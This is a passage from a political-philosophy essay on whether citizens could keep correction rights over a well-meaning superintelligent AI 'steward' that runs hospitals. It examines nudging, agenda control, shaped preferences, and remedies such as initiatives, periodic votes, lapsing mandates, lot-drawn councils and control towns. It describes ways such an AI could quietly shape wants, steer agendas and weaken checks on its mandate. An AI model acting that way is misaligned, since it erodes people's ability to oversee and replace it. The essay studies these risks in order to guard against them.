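Defenders of nudging are more relaxed about influence. Nudging means arranging a choice to steer people without removing options, making any of them much harder or more expensive to choose, or changing people's incentives. For example, a canteen nudges its customers by putting fruit at eye level. In the Circus Bazaar preface, Lukes reports the defence that nudges help people avoid mistakes and delays, and the criticism that they exploit biases and bypass people's reasoning.

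Suppose the steward also designs the form on which students choose a career. The steward lists nursing, surgery and research first, because it expects most students to be happiest there, and puts hospital administration on the last page. Any student can still choose administration, so a defender of nudging has little to object to. But if 400 students a year would have chosen it from the first page, only 20 choose it from the last, and the course needs 100 to run, the course closes. Although the form left every option open to each student, its combined effect was to remove administration, even for the 20 who chose it.

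The usual defense of nudging doesn't work here because it considers one person's choice at a time. The ability to run a hospital without the steward belongs to a whole society and disappears if too few people maintain it.

Lukes also mentions an alternative called boosting, which means teaching people to decide better instead of steering them. He cites research in which simple skills, such as understanding risks and probabilities, worked better than nudges. The steward could drop its tour of the ward and teach children to compare death rates. They would learn that machine-run wards are safer and how to check that. But skill with risks would not lead them to ask who could replace the steward, because they can't answer that question by comparing death rates.

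### Would people approve if they knew?

Another test is whether people would accept an influence if they fully understood how it worked and what it did to them. Most lies and hidden tricks fail this test, since people usually resent them when they discover them. But the lesson might pass easily. The steward could tell thirty-year-olds everything about it, including that it had left them with little interest in running hospitals, and nine in ten might say they were glad they took it.

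The British philosopher Bernard Williams held that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if the power itself produced that acceptance. By that test, such an answer is suspect, because the thirty-year-olds would be judging the lesson by attitudes it had given them. Telling them where those attitudes came from might not help much. In the experiments with a biased writing assistant, people's views shifted just as far when the researchers warned them about the bias.

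The steward could ask parents before anyone took the lesson. Their answer would be more independent of the lesson, but it would let one generation decide what the next should want. The parents might also be wrong, as people have often been about what their children should value. And if only the steward knows how its influence works, parents can't fully understand what they are approving, because they have only its summary to judge by.

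### The best defence of the lesson

Now suppose critics ask for an extra hour in which a retired manager explains how people used to run wards and why some of them miss it. The steward estimates that the hour would make some children nervous again and that five a year would die.

| Standard | The lesson alone | With the manager's hour |
|---|---|---|
| People live by their own judgement | Doubtful, because it removes a question along with a fear | Better, because children hear of an alternative |
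| Nobody has a master | Fails | Still fails if the steward could cancel the hour at will |
| The system brings out objections | Fails, unless something else produces objectors | Passes if some pupils go on to object |
| Every option stays open | Passes | Passes, though five more children die each year |
| People would approve if they knew | Adults who took it approve | Depends on whether the person asked took the extra hour |

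The steward's defence is strongest here. The steward can argue that no lesson is neutral. If schools taught nothing about the wards, frightening stories would shape children's views instead, and thirty would die. It can also argue that somebody will always shape what children want, and that it knows more and means better than anyone else who might do it. On this view, the five deaths are certain enough to count, whereas the extra hour offers only the chance that some adults will one day want something they don't now miss.

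*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) calls this appeal to good outcomes the strongest case for government by AI. In a related account, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, as long as they can judge its record. Parents already have every reason to keep their children alive, and the steward has an excellent record of helping them do so.

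The steward is right that staying silent also shapes opinion, so nobody can reasonably demand that it have no influence. But it doesn't follow that the steward should choose what that influence is. A country has to pick a side of the road to drive on, but that doesn't settle who should pick. The philosopher David Estlund calls this mistake the "expert/boss fallacy", because knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to rule.

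Rost's example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The court required warnings about the program's limits, and in Rost's reading it allowed COMPAS to inform a sentence but not to determine it. That distinction holds as long as judges can form their own view. If the steward only advised an education board about the lesson, the distinction would weaken each year as people who had taken the lesson at school joined the board.

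### Dahl against the guardians

Dahl argued against rule by the wise. In an essay drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he describes such rulers, whom he calls guardians, as people who would have the moral knowledge to recognize the public good, the practical knowledge to achieve it, and the virtue to pursue it. By assumption, a well-meaning superintelligent steward comes closer to this ideal than any human elite.

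Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, sets out three arguments Dahl gave for democracy. The first is that ordinary people are no less competent about moral truth than any ruling elite. The second is that even an elite that knew the moral truth would not act on it unless the people controlled that elite. The third is that only the people can say who belongs to the elite.

The claim about competence may not hold against a superintelligence, although being better at medicine and logistics doesn't prove that it knows more about right and wrong. Rost likewise thinks that a superintelligence might meet the demands for knowledge that Dahl thought no person could meet, and that the case against guardians would then need deeper support. The claim about control generalizes from human rulers, and the hospital case sets it aside by assuming that the steward means well.

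The argument about who chooses the elite is stronger. Somebody has to judge whether the steward is fit to govern. Its founders made that judgement before it had any influence over them, but the voters who renew its mandate twenty years later will have learned about hospitals from its lesson. Teaching voters from the age of six may have much the same effect as letting the steward choose who votes, which everyone would see as a problem.

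Shaveko rejects all three arguments, claiming that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others, and goes on to question universal suffrage. If this is true of people, it applies even more strongly to a superintelligence. But someone still has to recognize that greater skill. Dahl's argument is also limited, because it works best when people form their opinion of their rulers independently of them, and schools, churches and newspapers have always made that independence a matter of degree.

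### Judging a mind far beyond one's own

Rost argues that theories of government have assumed, without needing to say so, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls thought political power must be justifiable by reasons that all citizens can follow. Pettit's theory depends on people being able to tell when interference is arbitrary, and Raz's on their being able to judge an authority's record. It is doubtful that people could do any of these things if the ruler's thinking were far beyond anyone else's.

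Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools for looking inside an AI might solve the first problem. A diligent reader can follow a judge's difficult 200-page opinion because judge and reader think in similar ways. If an AI governs better because it can think in ways people can't, it might lose that advantage by using only reasons they could follow.

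Checks on power also tend to fail together under the steward, because they all depend on people's ability to evaluate what it does. By contrast, legislators who oversee a central bank can still see whether inflation is on target, question its officials and replace its leaders, even if the bank explains itself badly.

The appeal to good outcomes then runs into a regress. To judge outcomes independently, people need to know whether their measures capture what they care about, and the steward may be the only one that understands this well enough. The number of deaths is a sound measure of the school lesson's effect, but it leaves out the lost wish to run a hospital. A person who still had that wish would be the most likely to notice the gap.

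Rost considers the objection that this result is circular, because a framework taken from democratic theory will naturally fail an AI that by definition thinks beyond human reach. Rost replies that the framework isn't rigged, since it gives mixed results for courts, central banks and other existing institutions. This reply is not very convincing, because people run all those institutions, so they meet the assumption in question. Rost's better reply is that the failure shows how much the theories had taken for granted and leaves open whether the AI or the theory is at fault. Rost concludes that legitimacy and freedom from domination under such a ruler require new theory, which the paper does not supply.

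People sometimes judge minds they can't follow by their results. A patient who understands nothing of a surgeon's reasoning can tell whether she can walk again. Rost accepts this up to a point and suggests limiting an AI's authority to areas where people can assess the results. Waiting times and survival rates would qualify, but shaping what people want would not, because the steward would have helped form the views of everyone judging the results.

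## Which correction rights would still work if the steward influenced the agenda?

Limiting the steward to work whose results people can assess would do little good if it could also decide whether and when they were asked to judge those results. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl made final control of the agenda one of his conditions for a fully democratic government. In a passage that Carpenter (2023) quotes in *Agenda Democracy*, he wrote that the people alone should settle how an issue comes up for decision. They could delegate the work of drawing up agendas as long as they could take any matter back. So the steward may rank proposals for the ballot, provided that citizens have some way to vote on any proposal, however low its rank.

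Dahl listed "enlightened understanding", people's chance to discover what they want and what would serve their interests, as a condition separate from control of the agenda. A rule about ballots can give people that control without giving them that chance. Carpenter also warns against treating an agenda as only the final list of choices. For example, before petitioners asked legislatures in Britain and the United States to take up slavery, much debate had assumed that legislatures could not or should not touch it.

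### Letting citizens write the question

In Switzerland, citizens who collect 100,000 signatures within 18 months can force a national vote on a change to the constitution. Parliament may put a rival version on the same ballot. Voters can approve both and say which they would prefer if both passed, so supporters of change don't have to split their votes. Only about one initiative in ten has passed since the right began in 1891. Carpenter would not call all the others failures, because a campaign that loses the vote can still change what people discuss for years.

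Initiatives counter agenda control, the second face of power. If the retired managers gathered enough signatures, their training bill would reach the ballot as they wrote it, however low the steward ranked it.

Some form of initiative exists in 24 US states. John Matsusaka, an economist at the University of Southern California, compared state policy with public opinion on ten prominent issues in all 50 states. Policy matched the majority's preference 59% of the time, only nine percentage points better than chance. A match was 18 to 19% more likely in states where direct democracy was available.

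Other researchers dispute this. Dyck, Hussey and Lascher cite two studies from 2009 that cast doubt on whether initiatives bring policy closer to what the typical voter wants. Leemann and Wasserfallen (2016) found that the effect depends on how political conflict is structured, so initiatives can't be expected to bring the same benefit everywhere. Even if Matsusaka is right, his measure takes public opinion as given, so a steward that had talked everyone out of wanting human administrators would score perfectly on it.

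An initiative can matter without reaching a vote. In a separate paper, Matsusaka describes legislatures in initiative states as working under a constant threat of future initiatives from disgruntled groups. This is the benign form of anticipated reactions, in which the ruler holds back. The threat may also explain why legislatures dislike initiatives. Matsusaka told USC Today in *California ballot measures* that he had studied the laws governing the initiative process and found many more that weaken it than help it. One way to weaken it is to require so many signatures that nothing qualifies. The steward might recommend a higher threshold for a decent reason, such as sparing voters from frivolous questions.

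The steward could also influence an initiative while helping to write it. Carpenter recounts how Senator Chauncey Depew of New York slowed a popular proposal to let voters elect US senators directly by tying it to federal enforcement of voting rights, which Southern senators would not accept. The political scientist William Riker saw this as a deliberate trick, though Carpenter notes that if Depew was sincere, he was adding race to the discussion. Even without intending a trick, the steward could cause the managers' bill to fail by advising them, as a responsible drafter might, to include a tax rise to pay for their training scheme.

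Forecasts are harder to guard against. In 2016, Swiss voters narrowly rejected an initiative to end a tax disadvantage for married couples. The government had told them that about 80,000 two-income couples were affected, when the true figure was about 454,000. The government corrected its error two years later, and in 2019 the Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote, the first time it had done so for a national ballot. The initiative's supporters could go to court because the correct figure had come out and the judges did not answer to the tax office. If the steward made an honest error about the cost of human-run wards, citizens would likewise need the correct figure to come out and judges who did not answer to the steward.

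Initiatives have drawbacks even when they work. Collecting signatures takes months and favours groups that already have members or money. Voters can also pass badly designed measures, some of which would kill patients in a hospital. And the right to start an initiative is useless to forty worried managers who never learn about each other.

### Questions that return on fixed dates

Fourteen US state constitutions require a vote at fixed intervals on whether to call a convention to propose constitutional changes, even if nobody has requested the vote. If voters say yes, they elect delegates and later accept or reject the delegates' proposals. *Periodic Constitutional Convention Referendums* (Snider, 2026), an article by the leading advocate of these votes, gives the interval as 20 years in eight states, 10 years in five and 16 years in Michigan. New Hampshire was the first state to adopt the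 requirement, in 1792.

Snider argues that legislatures have a conflict of interest over rules that limit their own power, so they should not decide when the people may reconsider those rules. The same argument applies to a steward, even a well-meaning one.

Voters have not called a convention this way since Rhode Island's did in 1984. *Election Results for Constitutional Convention Calls from 1960 to Present*, a list on concon.info, which Snider edits, has 19 votes between 1965 and 1984. Eight led to conventions, counting Montana's in 1970. The list appears to record that vote as a defeat by mistake, since Montana held a convention soon afterwards and adopted its present constitution in 1972. None of the 36 votes between 1986 and 2022 led to a convention. This agrees with *Conventional Wisdom* (2019), a study of New York's 2017 vote that counts 31 failures up to that point. Rhode Island's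 voters refused again in 2024 and Michigan's in 2026, which makes 38 votes without a convention.

The record is not quite one of voters always saying no, because in a few cases officials or the rules prevented a convention.

| State and year | Share voting yes | Why no convention followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska, 1970 | 50.3% | A lawsuit over how the state had run the vote led to a second one in 1972, when 34.5% voted yes |
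| Oklahoma, 1990 | No vote held | The legislature left the question off the ballot |
| Hawaii, 1996 | 50.6% | The legislature argued that yes votes had to outnumber half of everyone voting in the election, including people who skipped the question |
| Maryland, 2010 | 54.4% | The legislature made the same argument |

In 1994, Oklahoma's voters refused to repeal the requirement, but the legislature still didn't put the question on the ballot. A fixed date for a vote protects people only if someone can force officials to hold it.

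Alaska shows why wording matters. The state constitution specifies the question that asks voters whether to hold a convention, but officials had added "As required by the Constitution" in front of it, and the state's supreme court thought voters might take the convention itself to be compulsory. When Alaska asked again two years later without those words, support fell by 16 points, though the gap between the votes means the wording may not explain the whole fall. concon.info (2014) found that eight of the fourteen constitutions specify the wording, but only one requires a commission to prepare for the vote.

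Michigan voters rejected a constitutional convention on 3 November 2026. The Associated Press called the result that evening, with about 15% of the votes counted and 75.5% of those against, according to *‘Money Out of Politics’ ballot measure passes, constitutional convention fails* (Dailey, 2026). Voters had also rejected a convention in 1978, 1994 and 2010, with between 67% and 77% against. Low interest in the election can't explain the latest refusal, because more than 4.8 million people voted, a state record for a midterm (Michigan Secretary of State, certified results announcement, 2026).

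### What were these voters refusing?

Michigan's voters seemed dissatisfied with how their state was run. They chose not to open the whole constitution, but on the same ballot they overruled their politicians on a specific matter, passing a citizens' initiative to ban political spending by regulated utilities and large government contractors. Republican leaders in the state House had tried to keep the initiative off the ballot by passing a version as an ordinary law, which Democrats said a later legislature could more easily weaken.

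Changes in opinion are easier to trace in New York's 2017 vote on whether to hold a constitutional convention, because pollsters followed it. *Voters continue to show support for N.Y. constitutional convention* (Hamilton, 2017) reported that voters supported a convention in May, although most had heard nothing about one. In July, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2017) found them in favour by 55% to 30%. They also favoured, by 65% to 24%, an independent commission to draw election districts, one of the changes a convention could have proposed. A week before the vote, Siena College (2017) found likely voters against a convention by 57% to 25%. In the vote itself, 83% voted no, the largest no vote on the list.

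The two pollsters surveyed different groups, which may explain some of the swing but hardly all of it. *Conventional Wisdom* surveyed registered voters during the campaign and concluded that the campaign's framing, cues from political elites and voters' practical concerns had made people unwilling to take a risk. But in polls from two states and a survey experiment, Blake and colleagues found that people who thought the economy or government was doing badly were more likely to want a convention if they saw it as a chance to fix problems.

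So neither contentment nor shaped wants explains New York very well. Voters seem to have changed their beliefs about what a convention would do. Likely voters told Siena College, by 60% to 29%, that it would be an expensive waste of time. They may have wanted the districting commission as much as ever. Asking the same people about the commission in July and again in November would have helped to settle whether they did. Steady support for the commission alongside a collapse in support for a convention would have meant that the campaign had changed what voters believed, while a collapse in both might have meant that it had changed what they wanted.

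Snider blames the legislatures and the interest groups with the most influence over them, because those groups would lose some of that influence if a convention met. In Alaska in 2022, opponents outspent supporters by almost 80 to 1. That year 70.5% of voters voted against a convention, compared with 66.6% in 2012 and 71.6% in 2002, so the result was not unusual despite the spending. The money might have prevented a rise in support or deterred supporters from organizing. Snider also advises against relying on opponents' stated reasons, because people seldom admit to seeking power. This leaves him open to Polsby's complaint about theories of hidden power, since nothing an opponent says could count against his explanation.

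Some of those reasons should be taken at face value. In Michigan, Planned Parenthood and Right to Life, which oppose each other on abortion, both opposed a convention. The state had protected abortion in its constitution only four years earlier. According to House (2026), in *Michigan elections*, opponents spent nearly $3 million and argued that special interests could use a convention to undo measures like that one. Marshfield (2024) thinks conventions deserve more serious consideration, but accepts that an illiberal majority could control one, that legislatures could sabotage one, and that interest groups could manipulate voters.

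The fixed date may cause part of the problem. When a legislature calls for a convention, politicians and the press have usually been arguing about why the state needs one. Ballotpedia's *Mandatory vote about holding a statewide constitutional convention* quotes the political scientist John Dinan, who points out that nothing guarantees such a discussion when the question goes on the ballot automatically. Six months before their vote, most New Yorkers had heard nothing about it. An automatic question can overcome the second face of power in the narrow sense that people get to vote, but it can still reach them before anyone has a reason to care.

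Suppose the law requires a vote every ten years on whether elected delegates should review the steward's hospital mandate. The law fixes the wording of the question, and a court enforces the date. The vote would also slightly weaken the third face of power, because a young doctor who had always thought of the steward as part of nature would see on the ballot that people had chosen it. But the steward could defeat a convention without spending $3 million. Voters would privately ask it what might go wrong, and it would truthfully answer that a convention could disrupt treatment. If they voted yes anyway, the delegates would probably ask it to draft their proposals.

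A better test of the result would begin before anyone campaigned. Officials could draw several hundred voters by lot, have people on both sides argue the question in front of them for a few days, and compare their votes with everyone else's. If they also refused a convention by three to one, the public's refusal would be more likely to reflect considered caution or real contentment. If they split evenly, officials would need to look more closely at the steward's answers. This test works only if people who don't depend on the steward can make the case for a convention.

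Long intervals between votes also allow more skill to be lost. The Citizens Research Council's *Michigan Constitutional Issues* (2026) notes that the question will next appear in 2042. A hospital manager who was 50 at the 2026 vote will be 66 by then. Asking every two years would preserve more of the skill, but each vote would create uncertainty for patients and staff, and people might soon stop reading the question.

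### When the mandate runs out

A lapsing mandate ends the steward's authority on a fixed date unless people renew it. This shifts the burden of organizing from those who want change to those who want the steward to stay.

Britain has made its army depend on Parliament's renewed consent for more than three centuries. The Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids a standing army in peacetime without that consent, and Parliament must now pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years. Without one, commanders would lose the legal power to enforce discipline. Members of Parliament debate pay and military justice at each renewal, but hardly anyone proposes letting the Act lapse, because an army without enforceable discipline would be so dangerous. Renewal gives Parliament a useful, regular chance to amend the rules, but nobody treats it as a real vote on whether to have an army.

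By contrast, three American surveillance powers, including one that let the FBI demand business records, expired in March 2020 because Congress and the president could not agree on a renewal. Investigators kept other ways to get evidence, so politicians could tolerate a lapse. Two cases don't prove a rule, but they fit the setter model, in which voters are less free to reject a renewal when the fallback is harder to bear.

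The law could therefore make a no vote reduce the steward's mandate gradually instead of ending it. Suppose the hospital mandate stands at 80 on the earlier scale, the median citizen wants 40, and each no vote lowers the mandate by 8 points for the next year. The steward proposes to stay at 80. The median citizen prefers 72, so the proposal fails, and after five such votes the mandate is 40. The fallback is then 32, so the steward can win 48, but the following year the fallback is 40 and voters refuse anything higher. The mandate ends up moving between 40 and 48, close to what the median citizen wants. If a no vote had ended the mandate completely, the steward could have kept all 80.

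This assumes that voters consider only the current year and that someone can take over 8 points of hospital work each time. The second assumption is expensive to meet because the fallback has to consist of people with recent practice, and a body other than the steward has to pay, train and test them. Otherwise the wards will face a sudden disruption even though the law withdraws the steward's authority gradually. Like a reset on an adviser's influence, a lapse ends the legal authority but doesn't reduce people's reliance.

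The steward could still affect the vote by forecasting how many patients each step would harm. An outside body could publish a rival forecast, but it would have less data. The slope protects people only from agenda control. If the steward had persuaded the median citizen to want 80, they would renew it at 80 every time, and the reserve would cost money every year for an option nobody used.

### Twenty-four people drawn by lot

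The German-speaking Community of Belgium, a self-governing region of about 80,000 people also called East Belgium, lets citizens chosen by lot set part of its parliament's agenda. In 2019, the parliament created a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, who serve for 18 months. The Council chooses subjects and convenes larger citizens' assemblies, also drawn by lot, to study them. Parliament must discuss an assembly's recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them. The first assembly studied care, including working conditions for nursing staff.

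Governments usually choose the subject when they convene an assembly of citizens drawn by lot. In East Belgium, citizens drawn by lot also choose the subject, so the government can't confine them to harmless questions. But they can't make law, and parliament can reject all their proposals as long as it gives reasons. The region is also small, and its politicians chose to create the system, so its record offers little evidence of whether the system would restrain a government that disliked it.

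A lottery can give a voice to people who share a grievance but have never organized. Suppose 2% of citizens are uneasy that nobody could replace the steward. A council of 24 would have about a 38% chance of including at least one of them. If the law drew an entirely new council every 18 months, the chance over ten councils would be about 99%. These figures assume that council members are representative, but people who accept an invitation tend to differ from those who decline. The uneasy member would still have to persuade 12 others to choose the subject, rather than collect 100,000 signatures.

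If the steward's influence had reduced the 2% to zero, there would have been no one for a lottery to find. Random selection is therefore a remedy for agenda control (the second face of power), but it works against the shaping of wants (the third) only while a few people remain unaffected.

The steward could most easily influence the agenda as the council's secretary. Members with no experience of government need someone to explain the budget, summarize the evidence and turn a vague worry into a question. If the nurse among them said she felt uneasy about the wards, the steward might help her phrase this as a complaint about night shifts. A council could instead spend its first weeks without the steward and choose its subjects before asking for any forecast. It would sometimes choose badly, and assemblies would then spend months on problems the steward could have told them did not exist.

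### Reserved time for an opposition

In Britain's House of Commons, government business normally comes first. The rules let opposition parties choose the subjects for debate on 20 days in each session, and 17 of those days go to the largest opposition party. Most of these debates change nothing, since the government usually has a majority. But in April 2009, the House passed a Liberal Democrat motion to give more former Gurkha soldiers the right to live in Britain, and the government changed its policy within a month.

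The government keeps some control because it decides when opposition days fall, and it can also choose not to contest the motions. In September 2017, Theresa May's minority government told its MPs to abstain on opposition motions about health workers' pay and university fees. The motions passed but did not bind the government. US Steel had responded to complaints in Gary in much the same way, agreeing that dirty air was terrible but doing nothing about it.

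Under a popular steward there might be no opposition party to give the time to. The law would then have to create an opposition, perhaps an office with a budget and the duty to make the best case for restricting or replacing the steward. For centuries the Catholic Church had a similar official, the devil's advocate, who argued against proposed saints. After John Paul II reduced the role in 1983, the Church recognized saints much faster. He also wanted more saints, so reducing the role may not have been the main cause.

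Such an office would directly counter the second face of power, control of the agenda. It could also help against the third, the shaping of wants, because on a fixed day every month people would hear someone they had no reason to fear or pity say that they ought to be able to run their own hospitals. The forty managers who had each given up alone would know whom to write to.

It would be hard to keep the office from becoming a ritual. An advocate who is paid to object may not believe the objections, and listeners can tell. The staff would also have to rely on the steward to learn how the hospitals work. If the steward wrote their briefings, it would be supplying both sides of the argument, but without those briefings the staff would often be wrong in public, and each mistake would add to the steward's reputation for being right. The law could require the steward to answer the office's main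 proposal with a plan for carrying it out, as well as reasons against it. Such a rule, which the House of Commons does not have, would address the problem of abstention better than extra days would.

### Places the steward does not run

None of the rules so far can reveal a want that has disappeared everywhere. To notice the loss, people need another community to compare with their own, as Crenson had in East Chicago. The law could keep some communities outside the steward's influence, with their own hospitals, schools and news.

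No government has done this deliberately, so there is no record to judge. The closest cases are communities that chose to live apart, such as the Amish, whom the US Supreme Court exempted in 1972 from sending their children to school after the eighth grade. Amish children grow up wanting different things from their neighbours, but their parents already wanted different things too. A comparison is much stronger if the people who stay outside are chosen at random.

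Suppose officials match twenty towns into ten pairs and draw lots to decide which town in each pair stays outside the steward's influence. After fifteen years, they count how many residents of each town want human administrators. If the steward's influence made no difference, the outside town would have the higher count in about half the pairs, and in nine or more of the ten only about once in a hundred trials. A result of nine or more would be better evidence that the steward had shaped people's wants than any interviews in a society where everyone lived under its influence.

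The comparison would not show which towns had the truer wants. Mayors, employers and newspapers would still influence people outside the steward's towns, and if their hospitals were worse, they might want human administrators mainly out of local pride. The comparison would also become less reliable over time, because the sick would move to towns with better care, young people would talk to the steward when they travelled, and the outside hospitals would probably use drugs that it had invented. Humans would have to collect the statistics for both groups, since the study would otherwise depend on the steward too.

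Whatever the study found, the towns would also provide a working fallback, which no other design here would do as part of its normal operation. They would employ doctors and managers who ran hospitals every day, including through a crisis, which the trainees in the quiet wards never did. A citizen elsewhere who was thinking of voting against the steward's mandate could visit one of the towns, and some of its staff could come and help if the vote succeeded.

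It is also the hardest to defend to the people in it. If the steward's hospitals prevent one death a year for every 1,000 residents, ten outside towns of 20,000 people each would lose 200 lives a year. Adults could volunteer, but the volunteers would be people who already distrusted the steward, which would bias the comparison. A lottery would avoid that bias, but it would assign people who never agreed. Residents could be free to leave, though this would weaken the study a little more each year, and a sick child could not leave without a parent's decision.
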